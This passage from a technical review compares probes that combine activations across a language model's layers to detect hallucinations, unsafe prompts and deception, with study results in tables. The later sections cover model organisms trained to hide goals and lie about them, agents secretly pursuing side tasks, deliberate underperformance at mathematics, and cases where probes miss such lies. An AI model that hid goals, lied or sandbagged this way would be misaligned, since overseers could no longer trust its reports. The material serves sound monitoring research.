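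The joined rule never does worse in the table because it has the ideal weights, but in practice it has to estimate them from limited data. Like the corrected direction, it can also do worse than the first layer alone if the noise is no longer correlated in new data. Averaging doesn't rely on that correlation, so it is the safer choice when all the layers are reasonably good.

### Averages of per-layer probes

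*HalluTracer* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it, by averaging the scores of probes at all layers. It compares this average with the score from a single layer, chosen using the training data so that the comparison is fair. The average had a higher AUROC in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.0055 to 0.0515. The largest gains were on the HELM dataset, where all six models improved by at least 0.03.

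In all nine combinations tested, the AUROC rose as the number of evenly spaced layers averaged went from two to eight, and averaging all the layers did at least as well as averaging eight. The full average also beat the average of either half of the model, so the useful signal was not confined to one region.

The gains are still much smaller than independent noise would allow. The signal-to-noise ratio rose by between 3.1% and 26.5%, whereas averaging just two equally good and independent layers would raise $d'$ by 41%. Either the layers share much of their noise or the weaker layers reduce the gain from averaging.

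Leaving out weak layers can limit the harm they do. *Telling FIBS* uses linear probes on six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and includes a layer in the average only if its training loss is below 0.6. A probe that always gives a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so this rule removes layers where the probe has learned little.

*Telling FIBS* also tests a design that joins the six layers at each token and compresses the result. The probes had to detect when an AI agent was secretly pursuing a side task. For most of the larger models, the designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the joined design reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. The joined design may have done better because it reads many tokens, while the averaged probes read only one. Both designs use six layers, so the comparison can't show how much using six layers improves on using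 one.

### Learned weights for the layers' scores

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested stacking for detecting unsafe prompts, using nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. The method of the same name computes three scores at each layer: one from logistic regression, one that compares the distances to the two class averages, and one that compares the prompt with its nearest neighbours in each class. It reduces these scores to 39 summary numbers, such as the lowest score at any layer and the share of layers at which the prompt falls on the unsafe side of the boundary, which is a kind of vote. A final logistic regression combines the 39 numbers.

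They compared this with two simpler forms of stacking and with the single layer that did best on validation data. The table shows averages over the nine models. The last column shows results on each benchmark when the probe was trained only on the other six.

| Method | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 68.6% | 0.842 |
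| Stacked differences of means | 0.911 | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Stacked logistic regressions | 0.954 | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% | 0.898 |

On familiar benchmarks, stacking logistic regressions raised the AUROC by only 0.013, but it caught 6 more of every 100 unsafe prompts at the same false-alarm rate. The gain in AUROC was smaller for larger models in two of the three families. For Llama, the gain fell from 0.019 at 1 billion parameters to 0.006 at 70 billion.

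On new benchmarks, the gain was 0.047. Stacked differences of means did as well there as stacked logistic regressions, although they had done worse than a single-layer probe on familiar data. This matches the earlier finding that the difference of means is often safer on new data. Sim and Park's measurements explain why: logistic regression separated the classes much more sharply in training but kept only 43% of that separation on average on a new benchmark, while the difference of means lost none. However, the single-layer probe in this test used logistic regression, so the gain from stacked differences of means could come from using more layers, a simpler direction, or both.

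Of the 39 numbers, the 21 that describe the level of the scores, such as the lowest score, reached an AUROC of 0.954 on their own. The six that measure movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next reached 0.900, and adding them to the 21 hardly helped. The useful information is mostly whether a prompt looks unsafe at many layers, rather than how its score changes between them.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) also stacked per-layer probes. They projected the activation at each layer onto one or more learned directions, then trained a second classifier on the joined projections. The table shows accuracy at detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B when both stages use the same kind of regression.

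| Test | Logistic, best layer | Logistic, all layers | Linear, best layer | Linear, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 92.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval general, with directions learned from the questions | 71.0% | 81.8% | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 57.8% | 61.4% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 67.9% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 63.7% |

The largest gains came from reusing directions on a different task, which is also where stacking helped most in Sim and Park's study. The losses on HaluEval-Wild are weak evidence against stacking because each test had only 50 examples and six categories.

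Beaglehole and colleagues also tested three models on harmful requests, toxic messages and untruthful answers, which gave nine comparisons. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Stacking improved logistic regression in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. It improved linear regression in seven.

Combining layers with a flexible second classifier can give a worse result than using the best single layer. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a non-linear method scored 0.814 on the best single layer. Using the same method again to combine the layers lowered the score to 0.689, while combining them with linear regression gave 0.815.

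### What joining every layer costs

Anthropic uses a linear probe on joined layers in a system that blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the probe, which joins the activations of all the model's layers at each token and computes a weighted sum as the token's score. It averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens during training and keeps a moving average in use.

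For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 entries, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to a classifier that uses more computation. The whole system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange.

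### When one layer is enough

Combining layers doesn't always beat a sensible fixed choice of layer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations of all layers and measured the angle between each example's joined vector and those of several hundred reference examples. They trained a linear probe on these angles and compared it with an ordinary linear probe at 80% of the model's depth.

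| Task | One layer at 80% depth | Angles between joined layers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Right answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe exchanges, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| Unsafe exchanges, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 |
| Success on mathematics problems | 0.779 | 0.818 |

The joined version was clearly better only on mathematics. Converting the activations to angles may have lost some information, so this doesn't test joining alone. Layers with longer activation vectors also have more influence on the angles, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer.

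The main advantage of this method is that a probe can transfer to another model, even one with a different number of layers. The transfer requires only the new model's activations for the same reference examples. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC margin above 0.5, the level of guessing, but the loss varied by task. AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959 on MMLU, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, keeping 58% of the original margin.

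For some concepts, the choice of layer hardly matters either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares truth probes at the final layer with probes at half and three quarters of the depth in nine models. Only one of 12 comparisons showed a difference larger than its margin of error: the difference-of-means probe scored 0.024 higher at half depth than at the final layer. One such result in 12 could easily arise by chance.

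Where the layer matters, choosing a good one can provide part of the benefit of combining layers. In Sim and Park's study, moving from the final layer to the best layer raised the AUROC on familiar benchmarks from 0.933 to 0.941, and stacking raised it to 0.954. A layer can sometimes be chosen without labels, and *Reading Between the Layers* proposes a score for doing so that uses only the geometry of the layer's activations.

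If a probe will be used on data unlike its training data, its layer should be chosen using some data that differs in the same way. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trains probes to detect when a model passes wrong values to a software tool. On data similar to the training data, the AUROC was high at every depth tested, between 0.92 and 0.98 across the models and types of error. On a different dataset, it peaked at 0.70 to 0.75 between 50% and 60% of the way through the model, about 0.10 higher than in the first layers. A researcher who compared layers only on the first kind of data could easily have missed this difference.

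## Does it help to train a small network to weigh the layers?

A small network that reads many layers usually beats a linear probe on one layer, but often by only 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC. It doesn't reliably beat simpler ways of combining the same layers, and it can do worse when training data is limited. Most of the evidence comes from studies of hallucinations (fluent but factually wrong answers), though the largest study is about deliberate falsehoods.

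### Attention across layers

Averages of per-layer probes and linear rules on joined layers use the same weights for every text, but a network can change the weights for each text. Suppose the signal appears only at layer 10 for half of all questions and only at layer 20 for the other half. The signal separates the class averages by 1, and each layer has independent noise with variance 1. A probe on layer 10 has an AUROC of 0.76 on the first half and 0.50 on the second, which gives 0.63 overall. Averaging the two layers gives 0.69. A network that puts a weight of 0.88 on the right layer and 0.12 on the other would reach 0.76. However, it would first have to learn which layer has the signal for each question, and what it learns may not hold for new data.

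Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built a probe of this kind, known as CLAP. It works in five steps:

1. The researcher saves the activation from every layer at the last token of the model's answer. A model with 32 layers gives 32 vectors.
2. A learned matrix, the same for all layers, compresses each vector to 128 numbers.
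3. The probe arranges the compressed vectors in layer order and puts a learned summary vector $c$ at the front.
4. Attention updates the summary vector with a weighted average over the layers.
5. A linear classifier turns the final summary vector into a probability that the answer is wrong.

Apart from some rescaling and other details, the fourth step is

$$a_\ell=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}},\qquad c'=c+\sum_\ell a_\ell v_\ell,$$

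where $q$ is a linear function of $c$, and $k_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ are linear functions of layer $\ell$'s compressed vector. If $q\cdot k_\ell$ is 2 for layer 10 and 0 for layer 20, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, as in the example. The layers also attend to one another, and a small MLP follows. The probe has one or two such rounds, and training adjusts all the parts together. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with two rounds has 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on one layer.

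### What CLAP gains, and over what

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning. The table shows the average AUROC for five models.

| Model | Linear probe, last layer | Neural network, last layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
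| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP beat the linear probe for every model, by 0.001 to 0.025. The gain can depend on a single dataset. For Alpaca, CLAP was 0.041 better on StrategyQA, which had only 458 test questions, but only 0.002 better on Natural Questions and 0.003 worse on TriviaQA. Two simpler methods beat CLAP in some cases. A linear probe on the best attention head scored 0.735 for Gemma, and an uncertainty measure computed from the model's output probabilities scored 0.697 for Llama 3.1.

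The last layer is a weak baseline, because concepts are often easier to read in the middle of a model. The tests on new data give a fairer comparison. For these, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer and tried several ways of choosing or combining the probes, using 20 pairs of training and test datasets. The table shows CLAP's average gain in AUROC, in per cent.

| Model | Over the last layer | Over the best layer on validation data | Over a majority vote of all layers |
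|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | 5.9 |

The gain over the best single layer ranged from −1.6% to 3.6%. The vote is a weak way to combine layers, and averaging the scores would have been a harder test.

The study includes a simple joined probe, which compresses each layer's activation, joins the results and applies a linear classifier. The table compares this probe with CLAP on Llama 7B. The last two columns show results for probes trained on factual questions and tested on questions about which country a city is in.

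| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, 128 numbers per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| Joined, no compression | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, one round | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.544 | 0.528 |
| CLAP, two rounds | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

On familiar data, both joined probes did better than CLAP. On cities, all four probes were only slightly better than guessing, and the differences between the joined probes and the two-round CLAP were within the variation between training runs. For this model, there is no sign that attention across layers helps. Transfer worked much better on Gemma 2B, where CLAP trained on TriviaQA scored 0.790 on cities, compared with 0.723 for a probe that pools over 20 tokens at a single layer. The pooling probe did slightly better on TriviaQA itself.

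The "fine-grained" in the title refers to telling right from wrong among several answers to the same question. Suresh and colleagues sampled eight or ten extra answers per question and added them to the training data. When they kept all the answers to a question in the same training batch, CLAP scored 0.881 on sampled answers from Alpaca and the last-layer linear probe scored 0.860. When each batch was a random mix of answers, CLAP scored 0.765 and the linear probe 0.777, so the grouping mattered more than the choice of probe. The grouping had a similarly large effect for Llama 7B and Vicuna, but almost none for Gemma and Llama 3.1.

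CLAP's advantage is also small when a system uses it to correct answers. In one test, whenever the probe flagged an answer as wrong, the model answered again using DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers. With CLAP as the probe, this raised Alpaca's average accuracy on TriviaQA and StrategyQA from 38.8% to 53.4%. The last-layer linear probe raised it to 51.6%.

### Reading the whole grid

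CLAP reads every layer but only one token. ACT-ViT, the network in *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), reads the whole grid of layers and tokens. It treats the grid as an image in which each cell is a pixel, with thousands of numbers per pixel instead of a photograph's three for red, green and blue.

To check how much the best cell varies, they first fitted a separate linear probe to each cell, meaning each combination of a layer and one of the first three or last three tokens of the answer. On questions about film roles, the best cell for Mistral 7B was layer 14 at the first token. For both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, probes at that same cell scored about 0.07 below the model's own best cell.

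The full grid is too large to process directly, since a 512-token answer from a model with 50 layers and 4,096 entries per activation gives 105 million numbers. ACT-ViT therefore shrinks the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens, keeping the largest value of each entry within each group of layers. A linear adapter, trained separately for each language model, then converts the activations to a common length. A small transformer of the type used for image recognition divides the grid into patches and classifies it. Because the adapters give every model's activations the same format, the rest of the network can be trained on several models at once.

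The experiments covered three language models and five datasets, or 15 combinations. The table compares each network with the best linear probe at a single cell. The averages are calculated from the paper's AUROCs. The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because its score comes from whichever of the six token positions did best on the test data.

| Network | Training data | Beats the best single cell | Average difference in AUROC |
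|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-ViT | All 15 combinations | 14 of 15 | +0.028 |
| ACT-ViT | The tested combination only | 11 of 15 | +0.017 |
| Plain neural network on the shrunken grid | The tested combination only | 1 of 15 | −0.035 |

The last row shows that reading more activations is not enough. The plain network received the same shrunken grid as ACT-ViT, but in nearly every case it did worse than a linear probe that read only one cell. A network with so many inputs needs either much more data or a structure that suits the grid.

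We can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from the layers, because ACT-ViT also reads up to 100 tokens while the linear probe reads one. A network that reads every token can locate the words that state the answer, and that alone might explain much of the improvement.

ACT-ViT can also transfer to a new language model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on two of the models, froze everything except the adapter, and trained a new adapter for the third. The resulting network beat the best single cell in 13 of 15 cases, by 0.020 on average, which is about as good as training the whole network from scratch on one dataset. Training the adapter still requires labelled answers from the new model, although fewer may be enough. For Mistral on HotpotQA, a network already trained on the other 14 combinations needed about 1,000 labelled answers to beat a linear probe trained on 10,000.

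In another test, the network received labels only from the other 14 combinations and none from the test dataset. It beat the best method based on output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases, by 0.37 in one of them. The researchers did not include a linear probe because they considered this test impossible for standard probes. But many of the studies above trained linear probes on a model's answers to some datasets and applied them to others. Without a linear probe for comparison, we can't tell whether the network transfers better.

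### A rerun with a simpler rival

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, tested ACT-ViT independently. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept each question's answers together in either the training or the test data. They also reported a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. A detector that only recognises hard questions scores 0.5 on this measure.

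Their own method, LOTUS, does most of its work without labels. It reads nine middle layers, 15 to 23. At each layer, it records the largest value of each entry over the tokens of the answer, along with the 5th and 95th percentiles. It also records the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. Each of the three summaries is a table $X$ with a row for each layer, or for each step between layers, and thousands of columns. LOTUS compresses it to

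$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F,$$

where $U_L$ combines the rows and $U_F$ combines the columns. It chooses both matrices to preserve as much of the variation between answers as possible, without using any labels. The three compressed tables have 896 numbers in total, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) learns to classify them. The table shows results for the two datasets with both measures.

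| Model and dataset | ACT-ViT | LOTUS | ACT-ViT, within question | LOTUS, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TyDiQA | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.819 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.835 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TyDiQA | 0.794 | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.813 |

The within-question scores are well above 0.5, so both methods detect more than question difficulty. They are stronger evidence than CLAP's results on sampled answers, which also compare answers to different questions.

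LOTUS had a higher AUROC than ACT-ViT in six of the eight pairings of four datasets with two models, though in two of those six the margin was 0.002 or less. ACT-ViT did better on TriviaQA with both models, by 0.011 and 0.031. TriviaQA was by far the largest dataset, with 99,600 answers per model, compared with 4,400 for TyDiQA. These results would be consistent with a trained network needing many labelled examples to outperform a fixed compression.

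One measurement, for Qwen on TyDiQA, helps to separate the effect of layers from the effect of tokens. Using the largest values from a single layer gave an average AUROC of 0.868 across nine middle layers, and using the largest values from all nine together gave 0.883. Combining the layers therefore added about 0.015 over the single-layer average, and at most that much over the best layer.

LOTUS can also transfer between models without labels from the new one. Sharma and colleagues gave the same answers to both models and fitted a linear map from one model's compressed activations to the other's. With this map, a detector trained on Qwen scored 0.874 on Llama's TruthfulQA answers, compared with 0.892 for one trained on Llama. Without the map, the Qwen detector scored 0.637.

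### Reading the changes between layers

A probe could also use what each layer adds instead of the activations themselves. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to score whether each layer's update comes mainly from attention or from the MLP, which can add knowledge stored in the model's weights.

Let $\Delta h_i$ be the change that a layer makes to the activation at token $i$, and let $h_j$ be the activation at token $j$. The size of the change in the direction of token $j$ is

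$$p_{ij}=\frac{\Delta h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_j\rVert}.$$

The method converts these values into a probability distribution $P$ over the tokens. It then compares $P$ with the distribution $Q$ of the layer's attention, using the 20 tokens that receive the most attention. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

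which is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 1. Suppose there are only two tokens and attention gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the update has the same distribution, the score is 0, which suggests that attention drove the change. If the update's distribution is 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.28, which suggests that the MLP contributed more.

Averaging over tokens leaves one number per layer, or 42 numbers for Gemma 2 9B. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters classifies this list. The list is much shorter than a single activation, which has thousands of entries.

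Zhang and colleagues compared the ICR Probe with several methods, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads the activations of one layer. The ICR Probe did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma on questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 0.814, compared with 0.718 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, where the classifier scored higher by 0.054 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.033 for Llama 3 8B.

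Using all the layers helped, but one layer accounted for most of the performance. For Qwen on the HaluEval dataset, the score from layer 11 alone had an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.800 for the network that reads every layer's score. In Gemma, removing the middle third of the layers reduced performance the most on three of the four datasets.

The ICR Probe transferred unevenly to new datasets. On Gemma, its AUROC fell by an average of 8.6%, slightly less than the 10.2% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. The researchers state that every transfer score for the other two models was above 0.6, but their results for Llama include scores of 0.566 and 0.593, both on TriviaQA.

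There is little evidence that changes between layers are more informative than the activations themselves. In LOTUS, using only the summary of changes lowered the AUROC in seven of eight cases, by up to 0.025. Sim and Park also found that movement from layer to layer added almost nothing to the scores at each layer. The ICR score may work well mainly because it reduces each layer to one meaningful number, which leaves less for a small network to overfit.

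### Four probes and 163,016 transcripts

*Telling FIBS*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained networks on a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation or fact. Another 18% come from settings in which a model lied in a game, under instructions or pressure, or while playing a disreputable character. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

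The labels mark knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. The researchers mostly used statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript, so that they didn't have to establish what each model believes. For example, the assistant might say that a test passed after a tool reported that it failed. These labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript, so the same data can train probes for many models.

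They compared four probes that all read the same six layers. The parameter counts in the table are for a model with 4,096 entries per activation.

| Probe | Tokens read | How it combines the layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One | Averages the scores of six linear probes | 24,582 |
| Network ensemble | One | Averages the scores of six small neural networks | 6.3 million |
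| Covariance probe | The final question and reply | Joins the six activations at each token | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | The final question and reply | Attention across tokens and layers | 7.3 million |

The covariance probe compresses the joined activations at each token to a vector $g_t$ of 64 numbers. It then calculates how these numbers vary together over the $n$ tokens:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top,$$

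where $\bar g$ is their average. Suppose two of the numbers are $(1,1)$ at half of the tokens and $(-1,-1)$ at the other half. In a second text, they are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The averages are zero in both texts, so a probe that only averages over tokens can't tell them apart. Their covariance is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second. The probe extracts 256 learned features from a smoothed version of $C$ and combines them with a separate set of 64 token averages in a linear classifier.

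The axial probe is similar to CLAP but attends across tokens as well as layers. It compresses each activation to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer. In each of four rounds, it applies attention across the tokens at each layer, then across the layers at each token. Separating these steps saves computation. With 1,000 tokens and six layers, comparing every activation with every other would take 36 million comparisons, while the two steps take about 6 million.

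On held-out transcripts from the same 28 sources, the two larger designs did much better than the individual probes. For Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe's AUROC was 0.998 and the covariance probe's was 0.997. Individually, the six linear probes averaged 0.925 and the six small networks averaged 0.956. The individual probes may have been undertrained, because they did best at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, and a higher one might have improved them further.

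Most of this advantage disappeared on the test described earlier, in which AI agents secretly worked on a side task. On Kimi K3, the one large model where the designs clearly differed, the network ensemble scored 0.94, between the linear ensemble (0.89) and the two larger designs (both 0.98). The network ensemble reads the same activations as the linear ensemble, so about half of the gap on Kimi K3 comes from a more flexible rule rather than from reading more tokens. Tuning may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers chose the training settings on Qwen, and a different setting on Kimi K3 raised the small networks' average AUROC on validation data from 0.917 to 0.946.

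Extra training data kept helping. Performance on the agents was still improving when the researchers had used all of their roughly 153,000 training transcripts.

### Falsehoods that the transcript doesn't reveal

Anyone who reads a transcript can spot a contradiction within it. To find out whether the probes can detect more than that, the researchers used three tests in which a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether a statement is a lie.

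The first test used multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. The researchers then added a hint giving either the model's usual answer or a different one, and kept replies that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. "Yes" is true if the hint agreed with the model's earlier answers and false if it changed the answer. The covariance and axial probes consistently beat the two ensembles, which is the study's clearest evidence for the larger designs.

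A simple alternative was about as good on most models. The self-report baseline uses only the model's output probabilities for the two possible replies. If the question is "Did you respond truthfully?", its score is

$$\log P(\text{No})-\log P(\text{Yes}).$$

Self-report needs neither training nor activations. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both self-report and the axial probe scored near the maximum. The axial probe did better on the smallest Qwen model and two of the Nemotron models. A probe that detected wrong answers might also do well on this test, because an answer that a model gives ten times out of ten is probably right in most cases.

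In the second test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, sometimes giving the official Chinese position and sometimes a truthful account. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the researchers kept only answers that a language model had judged clearly deceptive or fully truthful. These answers differ in wording, so a classifier that read only the text might also separate them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the probes detect what the models believe.

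The third test used eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven come from Cooney's study. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it didn't have, where a denial is honest even if the wording is the same. They trained a new axial probe on each organism's activations, using the same transcripts as before.

The axial probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The probe has 7.6 million parameters, but its median score of 0.908 was no better than the 0.913 median for self-report, which compares two of the model's output probabilities.

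Cooney's activation probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on 13 organisms, including these seven, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The later study used far more training data and a different set of questions. It also kept only the lies that a monitor had flagged from the organism's written reasoning and only the honest denials that the monitor hadn't flagged, so we can't credit the higher score to how the probe combines layers.

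A probe might also score well on this test by recognising a topic familiar from fine-tuning, since each organism was fine-tuned only on its own goal. The eighth organism, which the researchers built themselves, offers a partial check. When the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, it steers its answers about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For users on the free tier, it behaves like the original model.

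When this organism told business customers it didn't have the goal, the probe scored 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When it told free users the same thing, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Familiarity with the topic should have raised the score for both groups, so it can't explain the whole result. Familiarity may explain part of the result, because even for free users the probe ranked denials of the Bird Labs goal above denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75.

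The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the persona the model adopts. The persona that serves free users may not hold the hidden goal, so its denial would be sincere. Similarly, they suggest that the organism that does badly at mathematics may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks. When the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe's AUROC on that organism's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. A probe that reads the current persona's beliefs could therefore miss a goal that becomes active only in other circumstances.
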